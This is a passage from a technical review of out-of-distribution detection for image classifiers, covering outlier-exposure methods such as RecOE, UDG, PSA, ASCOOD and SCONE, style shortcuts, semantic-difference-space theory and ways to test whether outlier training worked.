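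On ImageNet, much of the gain comes from the new score. When Shen and colleagues froze the network and trained only the two bases, FPR95 was 46.8%, which is 15 points below outlier exposure and slightly better than Mahalanobis++ on the same frozen network. Also fine-tuning the network lowered FPR95 by another 10 points. It raised accuracy from 68.7% to 75.7% too, which is suspicious because the standard ResNet-50 weights usually reach about 76% without fine-tuning. If a preprocessing mistake hurt the frozen network's performance, the comparison is unfair to Mahalanobis++.

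The advantage shrank in a harder setting, with 100 ImageNet classes as ID and 800 others as outliers. Compared with outlier exposure, RecOE improved FPR95, which measures performance at one threshold, from 69.2% to 63.6%, but worsened AUROC, which covers all thresholds, from 85.8% to 80.8%.

The margin loss matters most. On CIFAR-10, removing it raised FPR95 from 4.4% to 29.2%, worse than ordinary outlier exposure. This makes sense because the fitting loss can be low even if both kinds of image use the same few directions. Removing the fitting loss raised FPR95 to 14.9%, and removing the overlap penalty raised it only to 4.8%. Growing the bases gradually made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered FPR95 on ImageNet by 2.1 points, about one standard deviation between runs.

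The outlier basis improves results less than one would expect from the design. A version with only the ID basis scored 38.2% on ImageNet, within a standard deviation of the full method's 36.3%. One with only the outlier basis did much worse, at 76.6%.

### Orthogonal is not independent

The overlap penalty measures the angles between directions in the two subspaces. Shen and colleagues describe it as discouraging "correlation between the two subspaces", but its formula contains only the bases and no images, so it does not measure statistical dependence.

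Suppose each truck is paired with a dog. The truck's feature is $(a, 0)$ and the dog's is $(0, a)$, where $a$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The two features are always at right angles, since their inner product is zero. But they are completely dependent, because the truck's feature determines the dog's. Both HSIC and the covariance between the truck's first component and the dog's second would be positive.

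Now let both features be $(a, 0)$, with $a$ set by a separate coin flip for each image. The features are independent, so HSIC is zero. But they lie on the same line, which orthogonality would have prevented, and no detector can separate them.

Randomly paired features are already independent but not necessarily orthogonal, so training with an orthogonality loss can make them more orthogonal. This loss also needs no pairs, because each outlier has its own angle to the weights or to a basis.

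### Images that fit neither subspace

$U_{\text{aux}}$ describes only the outliers in the training pool, so a new kind of image may fit neither basis. Because each error is the squared length of the feature minus the part the basis captures, the score in the shared-mean example simplifies to

$$S = \lVert U_{\text{in}}^\top z\rVert^2 - \lVert U_{\text{aux}}^\top z\rVert^2$$

Any part of a feature outside both subspaces adds equally to both errors, so it cancels in the score. A chest X-ray with feature (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) has an error of 0.82 under both bases and a score of 0. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector correctly rejects it. But it accepts an unfamiliar image at (0.6, 0.1, 0.7), which scores 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35 although its $E_{\text{in}}$ is 0.50. An unusual truck at (0.6, 0.1, 0.1) has the same score but an $E_{\text{in}}$ of 0.02, so only $E_{\text{in}}$ separates the two images.

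Using only $E_{\text{aux}}$ would be worse still, since any image unlike the training outliers has a high error and is treated as ID. This probably explains the 76.6% result for the version with only the outlier basis. Wu and colleagues' method has no outlier basis, so any feature orthogonal to the weights gets a low score, even if no training outlier had a feature in that direction. It fails when an unfamiliar image's feature lies along the weights.

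How much of the feature space the two subspaces cover depends on the network. The WideResNet's features have 128 components, so two orthogonal 64-dimensional subspaces fill the space, and every feature is the sum of a part in each. With ImageNet, the features have 2,048 components and each basis has 512 columns, so the two subspaces together cover at most half of the dimensions.

RecOE's uneven ImageNet results fit this concern. Its FPR95 was 7.9% on iNaturalist's nature photographs but 55.1% on Textures, where Mahalanobis++ reached 5.7%. ImageNet-21K contains many plants and animals, and close-ups of surfaces resemble neither its objects nor the known classes. However, Wu and colleagues' method and VPC also had an FPR95 of 56% to 60% on Textures, so the cause may be fine-tuning on this pool rather than the cancellation in RecOE's score. Testing the fine-tuned network on Textures with $E_{\text{in}}$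 alone would help to distinguish these explanations, because a sharp drop in FPR95 would mean that the score was the cause.

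## Keeping image style from standing in for class

Training on outliers rewards a network for using any difference between the outliers and the ID images, and style may be the easiest. The second meaning of "decorrelate" is to prevent this by making style uninformative about whether an image is ID or OOD. An HSIC penalty doesn't do this, because it doesn't relate an image's style to its ID/OOD label.

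### Photographs and drawings

Suppose all 100 in-distribution images are photographs of cars and trucks, and all 100 outliers are drawings of animals and furniture. Style then perfectly predicts whether an image is in-distribution. A network that uses only style reaches a low loss, but it accepts a photograph of a dog and rejects a drawing of a truck.

Now replace 60 of the drawings with photographs of unknown classes.

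| | Photographs | Drawings |
|---|---|---|
| ID images | 100 | 0 |
| Outliers | 60 | 40 |

The correlation between two yes-or-no variables is the difference between the two diagonal products, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

$$\frac{100 \times 40 - 0 \times 60}{\sqrt{100 \times 100 \times 160 \times 40}} = \frac{4000}{8000} = 0.5$$

This halving obscures a difference between photographs and drawings. Only 100 of the 160 photographs are now ID, so the network has to use a photograph's content to tell whether it is ID. But every drawing is still an outlier, so the network can still reject drawn trucks by style alone.

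Replacing the other 40 drawings would leave only photographs in training. Style would then carry no information, but the network would have to extrapolate to respond to a drawn truck. It can learn that a drawing can show a truck only from changes to the ID set. Replacing 40 of the ID photographs with drawings of cars and trucks gives both sets 60 photographs and 40 drawings, which reduces the correlation between style and set to zero. Keeping all 100 ID photographs would instead require adding about 67 drawings, since 67 out of 167 is 40%.

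Zero correlation between two yes-or-no variables implies that they are independent, but style can still be linked to the object pictured within one class, for example if all 40 ID drawings show trucks and none show cars. Real images also differ in many aspects of style at once, such as background, resolution and compression, so balancing one leaves the others as possible shortcuts.

### Known classes from the outliers' source

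One remedy is to take some ID images from the same source as the outliers. Yang and colleagues built their semantically coherent benchmark on this idea. Earlier tests with CIFAR-10 as the ID set counted every Tiny ImageNet image as OOD, including its Persian cats and Chihuahuas. They moved the matching classes to the ID side, then searched the remaining images for objects from ID classes that the labels didn't mention. These two steps moved 1,207 of the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet test images.

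Moving 1,207 Tiny ImageNet images into the ID set raised the FPR95 of an energy detector from 1.6% to 50.6%. The FPR95 of ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly adjusts the pixels before scoring, rose from 0.5% to 55.0%. A detector that separated the two datasets perfectly but ignored class would do about as badly. It would have to accept 95% of the 11,207 images in the new ID set, or 10,647. CIFAR-10 supplies at most 10,000 of these, so at least 647 of the 1,207 moved images, or about 54%, must be accepted too. Because the detector ignores class, it would also accept about 54% of the Tiny ImageNet images that really are OOD.

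The benchmark's training pool is the Tiny ImageNet training set with the known classes left in. To use it, a method has to find those images. Yang and colleagues' method, unsupervised dual grouping (UDG), does the following in each pass through the data:

1. Compute the features of all labelled and unlabelled images and divide them into groups with k-means, using 1,000 groups for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for CIFAR-100.
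2. Find the groups in which one known class makes up more than 80% of the images, and give that class's label to the unlabelled images in them.
3. Train on all labelled images with cross-entropy and on the rest of the pool with the uniform-target loss.
4. Train a second output to predict each image's group, so that the network also learns from the content of the unlabelled images.

If a group of 100 images contains 85 labelled dogs, the 15 unlabelled images join the dog class. If it contains only 70, the 30 unlabelled images stay among the outliers. The method recomputes the new labels in each pass, so it can correct earlier mistakes.

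UDG can break the link between style and class only if the network already places images of the same class together despite differences in style. It may group an ImageNet dog with CIFAR dogs, but it would probably group a drawn truck with other drawings. The truck would then stay in the outlier set and reinforce the link. The benchmark doesn't test this case because it uses only real images whose style differs little from CIFAR's.

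Peng and colleagues object that UDG has to call every pool image either ID or OOD, even early in training when its groups are poor. Their method, predictive sample assignment (PSA), sets doubtful images aside:

1. Train on the labelled images alone for 30 passes.
2. Score every image by its negative energy, which is higher for images that look more ID.
3. Treat pool images that score above 90% of the labelled images as ID, and label them with the network's own predictions.
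4. Treat pool images that score below the lowest 30% of labelled images as outliers (the lowest 10% for CIFAR-100), and leave out everything in between.
5. Train on both groups, with an added contrastive loss that draws together the features of each known class, does the same for the outliers as a single group, and pushes the groups apart.
6. After 200 passes, fix the selection and train again on it for another 200.

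The thresholds are loose enough that many images of known classes could be treated as outliers. A pool image of a known class that scored like the labelled ones would have a 10% chance of getting a class label and a 30% chance of being treated as an outlier. If 1,200 images in a pool of 10,000 showed known classes, about 360 of them would become outliers. These errors would do little damage among as many as 8,800 real outliers, but they would matter in a pool that is mostly ID.

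The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over six test sets. ET-OOD is an earlier method that replaces k-means with clustering based on optimal transport.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 50.5 | 80.1 |
| UDG | 36.2 | 75.5 |
| ET-OOD | 22.8 | 76.9 |
| PSA | 13.1 | 60.4 |

Filtering helps. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, adding only the relabelling step to outlier exposure cut FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 50.5% to 40.9%. PSA's lead over UDG is partly due to longer training, since Yang and colleagues trained for only 100 passes in total. Peng and colleagues' ordinary classifier already had an FPR95 of 46.0% before any pool was used, compared with about 58% for Yang and colleagues'.

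The doubtful group seems to matter, because PSA's FPR95 rose from 13.1% to 20.5% without it. Removing the second round of training raised FPR95 to 19.0%, while removing the contrastive loss raised it only to 14.7%. Adding a second round to UDG raised its FPR95 to 44.4%, which fits Peng and colleagues' view that UDG's selections contain more mistakes.

### Outliers made from ID images

Another way to match styles is to make each outlier from an ID image by destroying the parts that show its class and keeping the rest. In the opening example, this would replace the drawings with street photographs in which something unrecognisable stands where the truck was.

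Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts*, do this for novelty detection, where the training images are all ID and have no class labels. Their method works as follows:

1. Use Grad-CAM, which maps the regions that most affect a network's output, on an image and on a slightly altered copy, for example one with different colours. Multiply the two maps, so that only regions important in both stand out.
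2. Slide a mask covering 20% to 50% of the image over the result, and stop where it covers the most important region.
3. Distort that region with two strong transformations, such as elastic warping, and use the result as an outlier.
4. Apply mild changes of style to ID images and outliers alike.
5. Train a new network, the student, to match the features of a pretrained teacher on ID images and to differ from them on outliers. The detection score is the disagreement between the two.

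Mirzaei and colleagues justify this with a causal diagram. A hidden common cause, such as where a photographer works, makes certain styles appear with certain classes. Changing the style while keeping the label weakens that link, and changing the main object while switching the label to OOD makes the network attend to the object. They also prove that the error on real outliers depends on how closely the main objects in the synthetic outliers match those in the real ones. The match may be poor if, for example, the synthetic outlier is a warped landbird and the real one is a duck.

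The new method was tested on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with landbirds as ID and waterbirds as OOD. The training set had 3,420 landbirds on land and 180 on water. The method's AUROC was 76.5% when all test birds were on land and 74.0% when all were on water. Transformaly, an existing detector, scored higher in both cases (81.0% and 79.3%), although the new method had the best average over 12 datasets.

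A comparison within the same pipeline is more informative about style. Outliers from Dream-OOD, which uses an image generator, gave 82.4% on land, the familiar background, but only 71.6% on water. The drop was about 11 points, compared with 2.5 for the style-matched outliers. The location of the distortion also mattered, since distorting random regions instead of the important ones gave only 66.6% on land and 64.5% on water.

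Regmi's *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* introduces ASCOOD, which makes outliers for ordinary labelled classifiers. It computes the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to each pixel, keeps the largest values, multiplies them by a large number and adds them to the image. A small step of this kind would make the network treat the image as more typical of its class. A large step ruins the pixels that matter for the class but still tends to raise its logit, so the network wrongly assigns the result to that class with high confidence. Training applies the uniform-target loss to these altered images. ASCOOD also rescales every feature vector to a fixed length to limit overconfidence.

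Raising the logit helps. When the OOD images were unfamiliar car models, FPR95 was 40.8% with the gradient added and 60.2% with it subtracted.

Regmi's Waterbirds test differs from the one by Mirzaei and colleagues, so their numbers are not comparable. In Regmi's version, both kinds of bird are known classes, the correlation between bird and background in training is about 0.9, and the OOD images are landscapes without birds. In the CelebA test, the classifier has to tell grey hair from other hair colours, grey hair has a correlation of about 0.8 with being male, and the OOD images show bald men. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC in percent.

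| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, top probability | 60.4 / 77.2 | 56.0 / 82.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 33.3 / 92.6 | 100.0 / 70.2 |
| MixOE | 42.1 / 88.1 | 77.5 / 74.3 |
| ASCOOD | 11.4 / 97.5 | 42.6 / 86.5 |

ASCOOD's gain on Waterbirds is large, and its accuracy on the known classes stayed within 0.2 points of an ordinary classifier's. The external outliers for that test were photographs of cars, which do not reduce a network's reliance on lake and forest backgrounds. ASCOOD also used ODIN's score, with settings tuned on validation OOD images, so part of its lead may come from the score.

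The CelebA result is weaker support for the idea. According to the supplement to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, the outliers used were ID images with random noise added, which damages the whole image rather than only the hair. Outliers made from gradients gave an FPR95 of 46.6% and an AUROC of 84.1%, slightly below the 85.4% AUROC of CIDER, which uses no outliers. Outlier exposure had an FPR95 of exactly 100% in every run, which is odd given its AUROC of 70%. Tied scores may be the cause, so AUROC is the safer comparison.

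ASCOOD is also circular. It locates the bird by finding the pixels the network relies on, but it is meant to help when the network relies on the water. If a network relied entirely on the water, its largest gradients would be in the background, and ASCOOD would destroy the background and leave the bird intact. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, as Regmi does, probably prevents the worst of this. Regmi also found that changing all the pixels instead of the top 10% raised FPR95 on Waterbirds only from 11.4% to 13.9%, so precise targeting may not matter much. Since the bird's position is known in every Waterbirds image, it would be easy to measure how much of the change falls on the bird.

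### Known classes in a new style

Style-matched outliers help a detector reject photographs of dogs, but they don't teach it to accept drawings of trucks. For that, the training images have to include known classes in new styles. A deployed classifier receives such images anyway, without labels. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, describe the resulting pool as a mixture of three parts:

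$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)P_{\text{in}} + \pi_c P_{\text{covariate}} + \pi_s P_{\text{semantic}}$$

The second part contains known classes in a new style, such as cars in snow when the labelled images show cars in the sun. The third contains unknown classes, such as deer. The SCONE method aims to accept and correctly classify the snowy cars and to reject the deer.

WOODS fails at the first goal because it accepts as few pool images as it can while still accepting the labelled ones. It therefore draws its boundary tightly around the sunny cars and pushes the snowy ones out. SCONE leaves room for them by requiring the labelled images to lie well inside the boundary:

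$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{1}\{E(\tilde{x}_i) \le 0\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \mathbb{1}\{E(x_j) \ge \eta\} \le \alpha$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ are pool images, $x_j$ are labelled images and $E$ is the energy. The detector rejects images with energy above zero. The margin $\eta$ is negative, and setting it to zero gives WOODS. As in WOODS, a second constraint limits the classification loss.

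Suppose $\eta = -10$ and a labelled sunny car has energy −12. If the network's output changes gradually, a similar car in snow might have energy −7, which is still well below zero. Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes with logits $f/2$ and $-f/2$. If every snowy car lies within a distance $\delta$ of a sunny one in feature space, and $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then all snowy cars get the right class when

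$$\eta < -\ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}L\delta$$

With $L = 2$ and $\delta = 3$, the margin has to be below about −3.7. The proposition also states that the detector accepts these images, but the detector accepts every image, including the deer, because the energy is never above $-\ln 2$ with logits $f/2$ and $-f/2$. The proof therefore supports only the claim about classification.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with random noise as the new style instead of snow or drawings. Noisy CIFAR-10 images made up half the pool, and images of house numbers made up a tenth. The table gives accuracy on the noisy images and FPR95 on the house numbers, both in percent.

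| Training | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No pool, energy score | 75.1 | 35.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 37.6 | 0.8 |
| Energy margins | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| WOODS | 52.8 | 2.1 |
| SCONE, $\eta = -2$ | 58.5 | 3.2 |
| SCONE, $\eta = -10$ | 84.7 | 10.9 |
| SCONE, $\eta = -20$ | 84.6 | 19.0 |

Accuracy on noisy images trades off against OOD detection. As the margin widened from 0 to −10, accuracy on noisy images rose by 32 points and FPR95 rose by almost nine. Widening it further only made detection worse. The loss in detection is larger on harder OOD images. With scenes from Places as the OOD images, SCONE's FPR95 was 37.6%, barely better than the 40.1% of a classifier trained without the pool. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, replacing WOODS with SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.5% to 65.3%, but it also raised FPR95 on nature photographs from 10.5% to 27.1%.

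These figures also don't measure whether the detector accepts noisy images, which is part of the first goal. Accuracy counts a noisy image as correct if its top class is right, even if the detector would have rejected it. Bai and colleagues plot the energies of clean and noisy images, which overlap more under SCONE, but the share of noisy images accepted would be a better measure.

### Can outliers make a classifier more accurate?

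Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) report in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* that outlier training can improve classification, in contrast to the drop from 75.1% to 37.6% under outlier exposure. Their method, OAT, gives outliers uniform targets, as outlier exposure does, but is meant to make the classifier more accurate. They argue that a network trained on few images picks up features only weakly tied to class. Unrelated images often contain the same features, so training on them with uniform targets teaches the network to ignore those features.

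A classifier with two inputs shows how this works. Let $z_1$ describe the shape of a vehicle and $z_2$ the texture of the road, which happened to differ a little between the cars and trucks in training. The probability of "truck" is $\sigma(w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Outliers have no vehicle shape, so $z_1 = 0$, but their textures vary, so $z_2$ is 1 or −1. With a target of 0.5, the gradient for each weight is

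$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \big(\sigma(w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2) - 0.5\big)\,z_k$$

If $w_2 = 0.5$, an outlier with $z_2 = 1$ gives a gradient of (0.622 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.122 for $w_2$. One with $z_2 = -1$ gives (0.378 − 0.5) × (−1), which is also 0.122. Both outliers lower the weight on texture and leave the weight on shape unchanged.

Lee and colleagues' main theorems cover adversarial training, in which an attacker alters each training image to raise the loss. In this setting, the weight on the useful feature also shrinks, though more slowly. The theory assumes that the outliers share the weak features and lack the useful one. If the pool contains trucks, or buses with similar outlines, the same gradient also lowers the weight on shape. If the outliers lack the weak feature, they don't lower the network's weight on it. Outliers that share the style of the ID images are therefore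 useful for both accuracy and detection.

The next table sets these gains beside two cases of harm, with accuracy in percent. In all four rows the outliers get uniform targets.

| Source | Labelled images and test | Pool | Without pool | With pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2,500 CIFAR-10 images | Tiny Images, unknown classes | 65.4 | 72.5 |
| Lee and colleagues | all of CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images, unknown classes | 94.5 | 95.2 |
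| Yang and colleagues | all of CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, known classes included | 94.9 | 91.9 |
| Bai and colleagues | half of CIFAR-10, tested on noisy images | half of it noisy known classes | 75.1 | 37.6 |

The gain is large only when labelled images are scarce. With 2,500 labelled images from CIFAR-10, cartoon pictures of Simpsons characters raised accuracy to 70.1% and house numbers raised it to 68.6%, but neither made a difference with all 50,000. This fits the argument, because a weak feature is more likely to look useful by chance in a smaller set. The kind of outlier also matters, and some lower accuracy even when labels are scarce. On a ten-class version of ImageNet with 100 labelled images, a set of pictures without backgrounds lowered accuracy from 37.9% to 36.2%, whereas scenes from Places raised it to 41.8%.

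In both cases of harm, the pool contains known classes and the loss penalises the network for recognising them. But known classes in the pool may not explain all of Yang and colleagues' three-point drop in accuracy. Adding UDG's filter recovered only about half a point, and the full method about one point. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also found almost no change in accuracy with pools that were mostly ID images. Yang and colleagues used two unlabelled images for every labelled one in each batch, while OAT used one, and this higher ratio may have added to the drop.

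In Bai and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images hardly moved, at 94.7% with outlier exposure and 94.8% without. The damage was confined to known classes in the pool's new style, where an ordinary accuracy test would miss it. (The section on testing covers the loss of accuracy that Li and colleagues measured.)

### Which differences count as class?

All these remedies rely on a distinction between class and style that the data do not supply. A sketch of a dog is a change of style for a classifier of animals, but a new class for a classifier of art forms. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, define the distinction by the known classes. In their simplest case, the images of class $i$ are normally distributed around a centre $\mu_i$, with the same spread in every direction. The semantic difference space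 is the set of directions that one can build from the differences between centres:

$$S = \text{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \ldots,\ \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

Every direction at right angles to $S$ belongs to the covariate space, which corresponds to style. With $k$ classes, $S$ has at most $k-1$ dimensions.

Suppose three numbers describe each image: size, fur and grain. Cars are centred at (1, 0, 5) and trucks at (3, 0, 5). The centres differ only in size, so only size counts as class. Fur and grain count as style, even though fur would help to spot dogs. Long and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained to convergence ignores the style dimensions, which they call the covariate space. If a breed of dog is centred at (1, 4, 5), the classifier's outputs for it have the same distribution as for cars, and no score computed from those outputs can tell the two apart.

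The definition includes any shortcuts in the training data. For example, each Waterbirds image could be represented by two numbers, the first for the bird and the second for the background, with 1 for water and −1 for land. If 95% of waterbirds are over water and 95% of landbirds are over land, the class centres are (1, 0.9) and (−1, −0.9). The difference between them is (2, 1.8), so the background counts almost as much towards "class" as the bird does. The semantic difference space therefore describes what a classifier will use, which may not be what its user means by class.

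For nonlinear networks, Long and colleagues define the space as the inputs on which the true class scores depend. They then bound how strongly a trained network $f$ can respond to a covariate input $c_j$:

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial c_j}\right| \le \frac{4\,\epsilon}{p_m\,P\,k\,(b-a)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the training loss, $p_m$ is the lowest density of $c_j$ in the region considered, $P$ is the probability that an image falls in that region, $k$ is a constant that depends on the loss, and $b-a$ is the range that $c_j$ covers there. The bound holds only if all inputs are independent of one another in the ID data and the derivative is constant across the region. Long and colleagues call the result a conceptual extension of the linear case, not a full account of how deep networks train.

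The independence condition excludes the cases where style is most dangerous. For example, the theorem does not apply to Waterbirds, where bird and background are strongly dependent. The bound also depends on the range $b-a$. It becomes four times as loose if lighting varies half as much in training, and it gives no assurance about drawings if all ID images are photographs.

Long and colleagues tested their theory on DomainNet, which shows the same objects in six styles. They trained on 300 object classes in five styles and used the highest predicted probability for each image as the score. As the theory predicts, an object classifier detected new objects with an AUROC of 75.1%, while a style classifier was near chance at 51.4%. The object classifier should also have ignored the sixth style, but it often did not. The table gives results, in percent, for known objects in a style absent from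 training.

| New style | AUROC for flagging it as OOD | Object accuracy in it |
|---|---|---|
| Quick doodles | 80.4 | 14.5 |
| Infographics | 76.2 | 21.9 |
| Clip art | 53.0 | 61.7 |

When trained without outliers, the detector flagged doodles of known objects more reliably than it flagged new objects. Long and colleagues conclude that doodles differ from the other styles within the semantic difference space. The conclusion is plausible, since a doodle changes the shapes that identify an object. However, it makes the theory hard to refute, because the only evidence that a style lies inside the space is that the classifier reacts to it.

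They leave outlier exposure out of their study, but their definition extends naturally to a classifier with an added class for outliers. Suppose the outliers are sharp photographs of dogs centred at (2, 4, 0), while the cars and trucks are grainy as before. In addition to size, the space then includes the direction (0, 4, −5), which combines fur with the absence of grain. Along this new direction, a grainy dog at (2, 4, 5) is 2.5 units from the known vehicles towards the outliers, and a sharp truck at (3, 0, 0) is 3.9 units away, so the detector would reject the truck more readily than the dog. If half the dogs and half the vehicles were grainy, all the centres would have the same grain, and the new direction would be fur alone.

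## Testing whether the training worked

A low average FPR95 is weak evidence that outlier training worked, because the test may have been easy and the training may have made the classifier worse in ways FPR95 doesn't measure. The checks below compare the trained classifier with one of the same type trained without outliers, since the extra training is justified only if it improves on that classifier.

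### Outliers from a source absent from training

In the standard protocol for wild data, the outliers in the unlabelled pool come from the same dataset as the test outliers, so a detector can pass by learning to recognise that one dataset. Du and colleagues used this protocol to test SAL, which filters likely outliers from the pool. For the Textures test, they put 70% of the Textures images in the pool and tested on the rest. They trained a new detector in the same way for each of the other test datasets.

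The protocol does match one real situation, in which a developer retrains a classifier on its recent inputs and the next month's unknown images resemble the last month's. It gives no information about a new kind of image. (The benchmark that mixes ID images into the pool, which Peng and colleagues use, is stricter in this respect, because one pool serves for several test datasets.)

Du and colleagues also ran a version with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and the 300K random images as the outliers in the pool. The table shows FPR95, in percent, averaged over the same five test datasets. In both columns, 10% of the pool is OOD.

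| Method | Same source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 7.4 | 17.9 |
| Energy margins | 8.5 | 13.3 |
| WOODS | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| SAL | 0.7 | 7.5 |

SAL's FPR95 was about ten times as high with the new source. It still beat WOODS on this metric, but its average AUROC was slightly lower, at 97.5% against 97.9%. The networks in the second column trained for 50 passes instead of 100, which may explain part of the drop in performance. Even this test is fairly easy, because the 300K images resemble the usual test outliers.

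For comparison, KNN+, which uses no pool and measures the distance to the nearest training features, averaged 10.3% on these five datasets. Ordinary outlier exposure does better than KNN+ when the sources match and worse when they don't, although KNN+ was given twice as many labelled images.

Abbas and colleagues found a much larger drop for Medix, which filters the pool with median gradients. They used CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set and house numbers as the test outliers. For the new-source test, they used the 300K images as the pool's outliers. All figures are percentages.

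| Method | Same source, FPR95 | New source, FPR95 | New source, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 2.9 | 68.8 | 82.9 |
| Energy margins | 2.7 | 69.8 | 85.6 |
| WOODS | 0.2 | 69.4 | 86.8 |
| Medix | 0.2 | 41.3 | 87.3 |

Medix has by far the lowest FPR95 in the new-source test, but it accepts 41% of the house numbers instead of almost none. In the main experiments of the same paper, ASH had an FPR95 of 21.4% on house numbers. ASH needs no pool and sets most of an image's feature values to zero before computing the energy. It too had twice as many labelled images, but a method that trains on a large pool should not have an FPR95 20 points higher than ASH's.

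Changing only how the images are prepared can also affect the results. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, Du and colleagues put cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures in the pool and tested on shrunken ones. SAL's FPR95 was 43.1%, compared with 19.3% when the shrunken pictures were in the pool and the cropped ones were used for testing.

A low FPR95 on outliers from the training pool's own source but a high one on outliers from other sources is a sign that the training failed. The pool may then need more kinds of image or more varied styles. A developer with several sources of outliers can leave out each source in turn, train on the others and test on the one left out. Tuning also needs a separate source of outliers, because settings chosen on the test outliers will suit those outliers in particular.

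### Near and far outliers, reported separately

An average over test sets depends on how many near and far sets it includes. A detector with an FPR95 of 2% on each of five far sets and 60% on one near set averages 11.7%, which doesn't describe its performance on either kind of set.

SAL's FPR95 averaged 0.7% on the five far sets, but it was 24.5% with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the source of both the pool's outliers and the test outliers. WOODS had an FPR95 of 38.9% in the same test. When half the CIFAR-100 classes were known and the other half unknown, SAL had 29.7% and WOODS 41.3%. In both tests the pool contained the unknown classes, so a near class missing from the pool would probably be even harder to detect.

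Outlier exposure can also help on one near test and not on another. Wang, Vaze and Han ran tests in which the known and unknown classes came from the same dataset, and used the highest logit as the score. Outlier exposure raised AUROC from 92.5% to 96.3% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 81.3% to 80.2% on Tiny ImageNet.

If detection improves for far outliers but not for near ones, the pool probably lacks images close to the known classes. Changing the detection score is also worth trying. For example, a classifier with an added class can use its highest known-class probability instead, without retraining.

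### Accuracy on ordinary ID images

Outlier training can make the classifier less accurate on the known classes, because it changes the features the classifier uses to tell them apart. *BootOOD* (2025) attributes this risk to the wide variety of outliers the classifier has to accommodate. The drop in accuracy is usually small. In experiments by Wang, Vaze and Han, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 94.2%.

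Accuracy comparisons are fair only when the classifiers were trained on the same number of labelled images. On CIFAR-100, SAL reached 73.7% with 25,000 labelled images, while a classifier trained without a pool reached 76.0% with 50,000. WOODS reached 75.2% with the same 25,000 as SAL, so choosing SAL over WOODS lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points.

Overall accuracy can hide a drop in accuracy on a rare class. If a test set has 950 cars and 50 trucks, a classifier that classifies every car but only half the trucks correctly has an accuracy of 97.5%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each class, is 75%.

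If accuracy drops on only a few classes, this suggests that the outlier pool contains images of those classes and needs better filtering. A drop across all classes is probably due to the training settings, especially the weight $\lambda$ on the outlier loss and the learning rate.

### Accuracy on known classes that look different

A classifier can keep its accuracy on ordinary test images but lose it on images of the same classes in a new style. Li and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. The outliers came from OpenOOD's pool of shrunken ImageNet photographs. Each batch had 128 in-distribution images and 256 outliers, the outlier loss had a weight of 0.5, and training lasted 100 epochs. They averaged the results over three runs.

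The six test datasets were CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers, Textures and Places. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of them but not on the digits, probably because the digits look nothing like the natural photographs in the outlier pool. The gain on Tiny ImageNet is weaker evidence than the others because its images, like the outliers, are shrunken ImageNet photographs.

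For accuracy under covariate shift, they used three sets of known classes:

- STL-10, restricted to the nine classes it shares with CIFAR-10
- CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10
- CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 images, such as noise, blur, fog and compression

Outlier exposure cut accuracy by over 10% across these datasets.

Training towards a uniform target lowers the classifier's confidence. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest logit, but when training makes the logits for a shifted image nearly equal, a small error can change the predicted class.

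The style of the outlier images may have made this worse. Like the outliers, the images in STL-10 and most of those in CINIC-10 are shrunken ImageNet photographs, so a network that associates this style with outliers would also make flatter predictions on known classes in these datasets. This would not explain a loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose images are corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. Repeating the experiment with the 300K random images as outliers would show how much the style matters.

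One reply is that detection and robust classification are different goals, so a detector should not have to do both. Li and colleagues agree that the goals differ and urge users to choose between them deliberately. The reply is fair for a factory where a fixed camera photographs parts under constant lighting, because new kinds of part may turn up but the known ones will hardly change in appearance. It is also fair if a person will check every unusual-looking image.

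A user needs a classifier that can both recognise known classes and flag unknown ones when the known classes keep arriving in new styles and missing an unknown class would have serious consequences. For example, a hospital with a new scanner needs its X-ray classifier to recognise the known diseases in the new images and to flag a disease that was absent from training.

For such a user, the most useful measure is the share of shifted images that the detector accepts and the classifier labels correctly. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 850 of 1,000 images of cars and trucks in snow, but the detector accepts only 600 of the 1,000, and 560 of those have the right label. The classifier's accuracy is 85%, but only 56% of the images get a correct automatic answer.

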